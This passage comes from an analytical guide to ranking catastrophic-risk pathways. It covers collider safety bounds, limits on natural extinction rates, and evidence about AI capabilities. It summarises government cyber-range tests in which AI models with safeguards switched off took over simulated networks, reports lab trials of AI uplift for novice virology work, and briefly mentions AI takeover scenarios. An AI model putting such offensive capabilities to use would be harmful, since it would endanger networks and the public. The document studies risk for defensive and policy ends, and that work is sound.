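But the Observatory's argument is now about power rather than physics, and its evidence is an analogy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their country, and most of them could expect to survive the occupation. An AI in control could stop hiding, but it would still need most of what RAND requires: the objective, the physical systems and a way to run them without people. The disagreement is mainly about whether an AI could acquire those capabilities. A list of pathways should therefore have a separate entry for a takeover that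 ends in extinction, and RAND's verdict on nuclear weapons is little help in ranking it.

### What the Moon could prove about a collider

Physicists have had a similar argument about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, which smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical negatively charged particle of strange matter. If such a particle could exist and survive, it might fuse with the nuclei around it, grow, and eventually consume the Earth.

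There are convincing theoretical arguments that the collider can't produce strangelets that would destroy the Earth, but two groups of physicists also used natural events to limit the risk. The first group considered the Moon, which cosmic rays have been hitting for 4.5 billion years. Some of those collisions resemble the ones in the collider, so if they readily produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would be gone. The second group applied similar reasoning to stars, using the observed rate of supernovae.

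Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, compared the two groups' bounds for the collider's planned ten years of operation. The last column shows each bound multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive.

| Evidence | Upper bound on catastrophe | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, rapid destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
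| Supernovae, slow destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

Kent stressed that these are bounds, not estimates. They are all consistent with a risk of zero, which is what current theory implies, so nobody should report that the collider had a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth. But that bound alone doesn't justify calling the collider safe. Someone who has only a bound should ask whether they would proceed if the risk were as high as the bound allows. Kent doubted that the collider would have received political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

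Some of the physicists got this wrong. The supernova group claimed that their main bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but a risk at that bound would give the collider a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. The Moon group said that an early bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", then withdrew the reassurance after Kent criticised it.

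For comparison, Kent used British policy on nuclear waste, which treated an accident that might kill about five people as unacceptable if its annual risk was above one in a million. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. All the bounds in the table are far above that limit.

A physical argument may also give no basis for a numerical probability. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos investigated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They gave strong reasons to think it couldn't, but did not calculate a probability. Yet the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. When Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the work, Bethe suggested that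 Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

Confusing bounds with estimates can also put a ranking in the wrong order. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ times a year. The most cautious upper bound for a collider catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ a year. Sorting by these figures would rank the collider above the asteroids, but only because the evidence from the Moon is weak under the most cautious assumptions. An upper bound shows that one catastrophe is less likely than another only if the other's probability is known to exceed that bound.

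### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Humanity's survival so far puts an upper limit on the combined risk of extinction from all natural causes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, noted that adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards would leave out undiscovered ones. A limit based on past survival covers both, because an undiscovered hazard could have killed our ancestors just as a known one could.

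With a 5% cut-off, 80 years without a nuclear catastrophe gave an upper limit of 3.7% a year. A record of 200,000 years is 2,500 times as long, so the same calculation gives a limit 2,500 times lower, or about 1 in 67,000 a year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used two other cut-offs. For modest confidence, they excluded rates that would have given our ancestors less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long. For near certainty, they lowered the cut-off to one in a million.

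| Length of the record | Annual limit, modest confidence | Annual limit, near certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans, Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (modern humans, Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The weakest of these limits allows a 0.7% chance of natural extinction in a century, and the tightest allows about 0.01%. Other evidence is consistent with these limits. The median species in the human family lasted 620,000 years according to the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps. There have been 18 known mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, an average of one every 30 million years.

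An analyst can also combine one of these limits with the frequency of a particular hazard. If supereruptions occur about every 17,000 years, and natural causes have at most a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending the human line each year, then the average supereruption has at most a 2% chance of doing so. Archaeology supports a low figure, since communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the largest eruption of the past 2 million years, 74,000 years ago.

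### Only survivors can count the years

If humans had died out 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to study their history. Anyone who examines their own species' record will therefore find that it survived, however dangerous its past. This observer selection effect could make the past look safer than it was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that the effect is probably small, because the length of the record is still informative. If a species had a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year and took a million years on average to develop science, it would most likely die out first. The few such species that did develop science would have been lucky enough to do it early, typically within about 1,000 years, so their scientists would find a record about 1,000 years long. Our record is at least 200,000 years long. When they adjusted their calculation for this kind of luck, the near-certain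 limit moved only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, even if science was extremely slow to develop on average.

The argument fails if developing science takes a fixed amount of time. If no species could do it in less than 200,000 years, every species that checked its own history would find that it had survived at least that long, and it could infer nothing about its extinction risk from the length of that record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At an annual extinction rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. They think it would be overconfident to consider developing science early even less likely than that.

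They also point out that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, but this behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. The pace of development evidently varied a good deal between groups, but this evidence is indirect because art and tools are very different from science.

This problem is most serious for extinction. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it.

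### Old hazards and a new civilisation

Past survival gives no such limit for nuclear weapons or human-caused climate change, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. A later review, *Extinction of the human species*, concludes that extinction from external natural causes is extremely unlikely and that the danger from human activity is much more uncertain.

Baum (2022), in *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks*, objects that this division is too simple because our exposure to an ancient hazard can be new. For example, a solar storm would not have harmed hunter-gatherers, but it could disable the power grid that a modern city needs to pump its water.

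His other objection is that most of the 200,000 years are irrelevant if the severity threshold includes the collapse of civilisation, because civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 of them. With the 5% cut-off, 10,000 years without a worldwide collapse would limit the rate to about 1 in 3,300 a year, or 3% a century. Even that limit assumes that the first farming settlements are comparable to today's global economy. If only the past 150 years are comparable, the limit rises to 2% a year, which excludes very little.

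Baum does not put a number on the total risk. Modern conditions have also made some hazards less dangerous, because people can store food, develop vaccines and track asteroids. Even where modern life has made a natural hazard worse, the record of past survival is still useful for checking claims about extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that anyone who puts the annual chance of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870. They might have good reasons for believing this, such as air travel, but others can then question the size of the increase. There is no equally long record for the collapse of civilisation.

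### When the argument itself is wrong

All these limits depend on arguments that could contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what we should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the overall probability is

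P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

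A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals make mistakes in about 1% to 2% of drug doses, even though lives are at stake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

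Careful work on extinction also contains small errors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, including Ord, give e^(−20) as 1 in 200 million, when it is about 1 in 500 million. They also say that one supereruption every 17,000 years exceeds their limit of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, but that rate is 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the limit. Neither error affects their conclusions. Many errors are like this, so the share of papers that contain an error is a poor estimate of how often an error reverses a paper's main result.

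Ord and colleagues separate an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations to locate the more serious flaws. For instance, an astronomer predicting an asteroid's path needs a theory of gravity, a model that includes the right planets, and correct arithmetic. If the theory has a 99.99% chance of being good enough, the model 99% and the arithmetic 99.9% (invented figures), the whole argument has a 98.9% chance of being sound, and most of the doubt comes from the model.

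If a risk is stated as one in a billion, nearly any correction for a mistake would be upwards, because there is almost no room below it. For a stated risk of 10%, a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

How much the formula weakens a limit depends heavily on the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and nobody can look that chance up. If it is one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example falls to two in a billion. One sensible choice is the probability we would have given the catastrophe without the argument. An argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can then reduce that probability by a factor of about 1,000 at most, however small the figure in its conclusion.

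Moderate limits change little when we allow for flawed reasoning. Suppose the reasoning behind the limit of 1 in 14,000 a year on natural extinction has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the annual risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The limit rises only to about 1 in 12,000. Under the same assumptions, the tightest limit rises from 1 in 870,000 to about 1 in 90,000, which removes most of the benefit of the longer record. The smallest bound for the collider, 2 × 10⁻¹¹, is even more vulnerable because it would need almost perfect confidence in its assumptions. Kent notes that neither group of physicists put a number on their confidence.

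Limits from basic physics are stronger, but applying them still requires a model. Physicists have tested the conservation of energy in so many ways that the chance of its failing is surely far below 1 in 1,000. But to use it to limit what the self-copying machine could do, someone has to work out how much energy the machine could obtain, and they could overlook a source. The supposed maximum magnitude of 8.2 for earthquakes off Japan shows how such estimates can fail. Without violating any law of physics, the 2011 earthquake released about 16 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.2 earthquake.

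A second argument can help a great deal if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Kent warns that the theoretical case for the collider's safety and the seemingly independent evidence from the Moon are in fact linked, because the bound from the Moon also relies on theory about how strangelets would form and behave. If that theory is wrong, both arguments could fail.

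A pathway that would break a well-tested law of physics can go at the bottom of the ranking, and few people will need to review it again. A pathway that seems impossible only because of a model, such as a forecast of the ash from a nuclear war, should stay on the list with the model noted beside it, so that its rank can change if the model does.

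## Weighing evidence that the means exist

Physics allows many catastrophes that nobody can currently cause. If a pathway depends on people or machines, its rank should therefore depend partly on capability evidence, meaning observations showing that an actor, a device or an AI system can carry out one of the pathway's steps.

For nuclear weapons, the evidence that the means exist is about as strong as such evidence can be. About 12,000 warheads exist, and two earlier bombs destroyed cities. We have no such stockpile to count for a virus that someone designs with AI, or for an AI that breaks into a country's computer networks. The evidence for those two threats comes mostly from exams, simulations and experiments, some of which are much closer to the real step than others.

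### Four grades of evidence

| Grade | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | An AI model answers questions about virology | Doing the work |
| Simulated task | A model attacks a mock company network | Real defenders and real consequences |
| Supervised trial | Beginners attempt laboratory work with and without AI | Obtaining materials, avoiding the police |
| Real event | Someone carries out an attack | Whether a much larger attack would work |

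*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, uses a similar scale for biology. The scale runs from tests of factual recall, through applied tasks, to studies of how much AI improves people's performance ("uplift").

A high score at one grade of evidence may not carry over to the next. Models had already outscored experts on difficult virology questions before *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested them on multi-step biology tasks on a computer, where the leading models also matched or beat human experts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a 2026 study covering eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. But in the largest trial in a physical laboratory, AI made no significant difference to how many beginners finished the work.

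Real events are the most direct evidence, but they can be hard to interpret. In November 2026 a cyber-attack disrupted some online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, though regular payments continued. Prime minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that investigators had not finished their forensic work and that the government had not named the tools. The attack is conclusive evidence that someone could disrupt a government department, weaker evidence that AI enabled it, and almost no evidence about whether anyone could carry out an attack that kills 10 million people.

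### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It tested whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, would help beginners with the kind of work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

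The study randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

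The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

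Other results tended to favour AI. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had chosen in advance.

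The trial left out some difficulties that a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and its materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. The trial also left out some advantages an attacker might have, such as scientific training, more time or better tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

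The trial is also weak evidence about newer models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with planning that people could do entirely at a computer. They found that only 29 people in the AI group had worked from a plan that could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) then succeeded at the bench. The original data had suggested that 56 people got the planning right, which put the success rate at 21% and made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

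The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 56 had worked from a sound plan and succeeded 41% of the time, about 23 would have completed the task, nearly twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a good plan despite bad advice may also have been better at the practical work.

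*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity specialists take too much comfort from beginners' inexperience. The trial gives this view some support, since 55% of the people without AI grew cells successfully, more than the researchers had expected. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence.

A new trial would be more informative than another analysis of the old one. The AI company Reflection ran a small study for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, but participants only wrote plans, which nobody tested in a laboratory, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection was still in the early stages of its laboratory trials. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a completed trial like Hong's using 2026 models.

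### Breaking into imaginary companies

Attacks on computers are easier to test, because a simulated network can be built from the same software as a real one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, calls such a network a "cyber range". One of its ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

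In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

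Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would have six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. A range called Cooling Tower provides better evidence of progress, because the older version could not complete it and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Both ranges were easy targets in some respects. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

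AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. It expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 12 out of 12. If its true success rate on this range were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

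The result is still weaker evidence than a real attack would be. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main differences. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security team, and it was smaller and simpler than most companies' networks. A mistake in its configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

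AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since a larger budget or better tools might improve their performance. But the perfect score is not a minimum success rate against real companies, where a security team might stop the models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the test provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

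### What a failed test is worth

Passing a test can prove that a system has an ability, at least under the test's conditions, but failing it may mean either that the system lacks the ability or that the test missed it.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A test detects the capability 60% of the time when it is there, and never gives a false positive. The model fails. There are two ways this could have happened:

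- the model has the capability and the test missed it, with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2;
- the model doesn't have the capability, with a probability of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The chance that the model has the capability is now 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. That is a real reduction, but nobody should record the capability as absent on this evidence. The result depends heavily on how good the test is:

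| Chance of detecting a real capability | Probability after one failure, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Repeating the test helps if the failures are independent. With the 60% test, a second failure lowers the probability to 14%, and a fifth lowers it to 1%. But repeated failures often have the same cause. If the model fails because its software tools are poor, running it four more times with the same tools adds very little evidence.

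The Cooling Tower range was supposed to test attacks on industrial equipment, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before it. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The range had almost no chance of detecting that skill, so the failure should barely have changed anyone's opinion of it.

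The same arithmetic applies to the laboratory trial. Someone who began with a 50% belief that AI doubled the odds of success, as opposed to making no difference, should not have moved very far. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. Allowing for a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability after the null result is

(0.5 × 0.64) ÷ (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 40%

For a tripling, which the trial was more likely to detect, the probability is 22%. These figures take into account only that the result was not significant. Slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it, but the pooled estimate favoured AI, so a fuller analysis could raise or lower the probability. Under the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from such a low success rate.

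The detection rate usually comes from judgement, but testers can check it by giving the test to someone known to have the skill. If human experts fail a simulated attack half the time, a model's failure is weak evidence that it is less skilled than they are.

### Capability, misuse and harm

Proof that the means exist does not show that anyone will use them, or that the attempt would succeed. An analyst can separate these questions by writing the probability of a catastrophe as

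P(capability exists) × P(misused, given it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

where "harm" means harm above the severity threshold. This is a short version of a causal chain, so each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. For an accident, or an AI that acts without instructions, the middle term becomes the chance that the capability comes into play at all.

Tests of AI models mostly inform only the first term. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) objects that published estimates of AI risk largely stop there. It describes capabilities as sources of risk and test scores as inputs to a risk model, which also has to cover who would attack, what they would attack and how the harm would follow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing cybersecurity method that does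 some of this. The method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), separates how often attackers try, how vulnerable the target is, and how much an attack would cost.

The formula also limits how much a test can change the estimate. For example, a pathway with invented probabilities of 50% for capability, 10% for misuse and 2% for harm has a total probability of 0.1%. A test proving that the capability exists raises the total to 0.2%, and further evidence of capability can't raise it more. If the analyst had started with a 1% chance that the capability existed, the same proof would have multiplied the total by 100. Spectacular test results should therefore change a ranking most where people had doubted that the capability was possible.

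A proven capability can also rank below an unproven one:

| Pathway (invented figures) | Capability | Misuse | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |

Someone who ranks by capability evidence alone would put A first, although B is ten times as likely.

Misuse depends on intent and opportunity. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to make those actors faster and more efficient. Evidence about goals has to come from what people have tried, planned or said. A criminal who encrypts a company's files for ransom needs a victim who can pay, so even many such attacks are poor evidence that anyone wants to kill millions of people. But capability may affect intent, since an easy, inexpensive attack could tempt people who would not have attempted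 a difficult one.

Opportunity depends on who can get the tools. A company can restrict access to its best model or train it to refuse certain requests, but it loses much of that control over an "open-weight" model, which anyone can download and run. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 from February on its separate cyber tasks. That puts open-weight models about four months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that came later.

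The number of attacks is more direct evidence of misuse. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may be due to victims becoming more likely to suspect AI or to report attacks.

Whether misuse leads to harm depends largely on defences. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* summarises the NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026. The agency received 1,831 reports of cyber-attacks and classed 80 of them, about 4%, as nationally significant. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began through four familiar routes, including phishing emails and the misuse of valid accounts. Defenders could therefore stop many attacks with measures they already know about, and an attacker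 may not need anything as skilled as GPT-6.2 Astra to get in.

The absence of a disaster does not prove that a capability is absent, because a catastrophe requires all three terms. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. That could be because nobody with access wanted to cause one, because safeguards stopped those who did, or because defences held. The record since the release was also very short.

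### When the evidence expires

A ranking published in November 2026 could have accurately stated that no AI model had broken into a hardened network in AISI's tests, but by 2 December at least one had. Engadget reports that the NCSC advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

AISI has also tried to measure how quickly such evidence becomes outdated. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend. The tasks would become 2.8 times as long in a year at the first rate and almost six times as long at the second. AISI stresses that the trend is not a forecast, and that its longest tasks were too few and too easy to measure the newest models properly.

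Evidence that an AI model failed at a task goes out of date faster than evidence that it succeeded. A model that could break into a network in April can probably still break into an identical one in December, although real defenders may have improved their networks since. But if the model failed in April, its successor may already have succeeded. A ranking should therefore give the date of its evidence, the versions that the testers used and the conditions of the test. For example, "AI cannot do this" should become something like "GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy in any attempt, with its safeguards off, as of 1 December 2026".

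The author should also state in advance what would change the order. For a ranking that includes AI-assisted attacks with viruses and computers, the conditions might be:

- raise the virus entry if a laboratory trial with 2026 models finds that AI at least doubles beginners' success rate, and lower it if a trial with 320 people in each group finds no increase;
- raise the computer entry if a model solves a range that a human security team is actively defending;
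- raise it also if an open-weight model solves Zero Energy;
- review both entries after six months even if none of this has happened.

Writing the conditions down beforehand makes it harder for the author to explain away an unwelcome result. Someone also has to do the revising, and Jackson and colleagues argue that progress in modelling AI risk will depend partly on institutions that can maintain and update the models over time.

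Some other entries need checking less often than every six months. A yearly check is normally enough for warhead counts, which change slowly, unless a state suddenly acquires or gives up its weapons. The estimated rate of supereruptions needs revising only when geologists find new deposits or redate old ones.

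## Combining the evidence into one order

An analyst now has three judgements about each pathway: how fully anyone can describe its mechanism, how strong the evidence is that the means exist, and how tightly physical limits constrain it. A pathway often rates high on one and low on another. One catastrophe may have a clear mechanism that nobody has the means to carry out, while another is middling on all three. To rank them together, the analyst has to decide how far a strength on one judgement makes up for a weakness on another.

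The aim is to rank the five invented pathways below by likelihood, using the same severity threshold and period for each. A score of 5 is the most favourable to the catastrophe happening, and a 1 for physical feasibility means the pathway would break a well-tested law of physics.

| Pathway | Mechanism | Capability | Physical feasibility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 100 |
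| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

With the same evidence, C ranks above B by 10 to 9 if the analyst adds the scores, but B ranks above C by 27 to 20 if the analyst multiplies them.

### Four ways to order the five

One procedure is to exclude whatever physical limits forbid, which removes E, and then order the rest. The argument for starting with exclusion is that nothing can make up for an impossible step. Adding the scores instead puts E level with B, because E's clear description and promising experiments offset its lack of energy. But exclusion does not order A, B, C and D, so the analyst needs another procedure for them. A mistaken exclusion is also hard to correct, because people tend to stop checking an entry once it is off the list.

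Dominance is a more cautious way to compare the remaining pathways. One pathway ranks above another only if it is at least as strong on every criterion and stronger on at least one. A then ranks above B, C and D, and both B and C rank above D. The order of B and C is undecided because C has the clearer mechanism and B has the better evidence of capability.

Dominance needs no rule for trading one criterion against another. It needs only an order for the scores on each criterion, so letters from "a" to "e" would work as well as numbers. But it leaves many pairs undecided. If three criteria are unrelated and no scores tie, one of two pathways will dominate the other only a quarter of the time. With five criteria, that falls to about 6%. Dominance can also mislead if the analyst has left out a criterion. Nobody scored these pathways for whether anyone wants to carry them out, so A could still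 be less likely than B.

Adding or multiplying the scores ranks every pathway, which is probably why people like doing it. Addition lets a high score offset a low one. Multiplication penalises a low score more heavily and seems to suit a chain of steps that must all succeed. Both methods give a complete order even where the evidence doesn't support one.

The analyst can instead place the pathways in tiers, with A at the top, B and C in the middle, and D at the bottom. Pathways share a tier when the evidence does not settle their order, so readers can see that nobody knows whether B or C is more likely. But someone who can afford to address only one of the two gets no help in choosing. Tiers also make the gap between neighbouring pathways look large when a boundary separates them.

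A pathway doesn't always fit into a single tier. Suppose E's low feasibility score came from a doubtful model, so the analyst raises it to 2 and keeps E on the list. The analyst now can't rank E against B, C or D, because its mechanism is at least as clear as theirs but its feasibility is lower. E also can't share a tier with all three, because B and C both rank above D. The analyst should list E as "middle or bottom tier" rather than force it into one.

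For most rankings of catastrophes, the safest way to combine the evidence is to exclude physically impossible pathways, rank the rest by dominance where possible, and group those left unordered into tiers. The scores are still useful for comparing pathways one criterion at a time, but an analyst has to explain what each number means before adding or multiplying them.

### What a 3 stands for

The scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning they show only order. A 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high, and the step from 1 to 2 may be much larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5. Relabeling the levels from 1–5 to 3–7 would keep the same order on every criterion, but multiplying the new scores would give B 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and C 7 × 3 × 6 = 126, so C would overtake B.

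A defined scale removes the ambiguity. Suppose each score stands for the probability that the pathway gets past one obstacle, given that it has got past the others. The probability of the whole pathway is then the product of the three. Here are two possible scales:

| What the scores 1 to 5 stand for | B (3, 3, 3) | C (5, 1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% | 22% | 16% |
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

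On the evenly spaced scale, B is more likely, and multiplying the original scores gives the right order. On the other scale, each additional point multiplies the probability by ten, so adding scores has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, and C is more likely. The correct method therefore depends on the scale, and a scorer who wrote down a 3 without knowing whether it meant 60% or 1% has not given enough information to choose between them.

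Neither scale can represent E, because an impossible step has a probability of zero and neither scale includes zero. That is another reason to exclude impossible pathways before doing any arithmetic.

Definitions also help when the scores are not probabilities. For capability, a 2 might mean "a model has passed a knowledge test" and a 4 "people have done this step in a supervised trial". Two scorers could then check whether they agree about the facts. They still couldn't learn anything by multiplying the scores, because a 4 ranks above a 2 but doesn't mean twice as much capability.

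### The colours of a risk matrix

Many organisations use a similar shortcut, the risk matrix, to combine likelihood with harm. It is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell is coloured by priority, usually green for low, yellow for medium and red for high.

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, analyzed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that typical ones could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. One reason is that a single cell can contain very different risks. For example, a cell might cover events with an annual chance of 0.1% to 1% that would kill 1 million to 10 million people. The expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year at one corner of that cell and 100,000 at the opposite corner.

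A coarse order might still be better than none, but Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequent harms are small and rare ones are large. In his example, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each at 0.5. A hazard below 0.5 on both is green, a hazard above 0.5 on both is red, and any other is yellow. Now suppose that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75:

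- a hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is yellow, and its expected harm is 0.065;
- a hazard with a likelihood of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is green, and its expected harm is 0.14.

Every yellow hazard on the line has a lower expected harm than every green one. A yellow hazard has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its expected harm is always less than 0.125. A green one has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so its expected harm is at least 0.125. Someone who dealt with the yellow hazards first would therefore do worse than someone who chose at random. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

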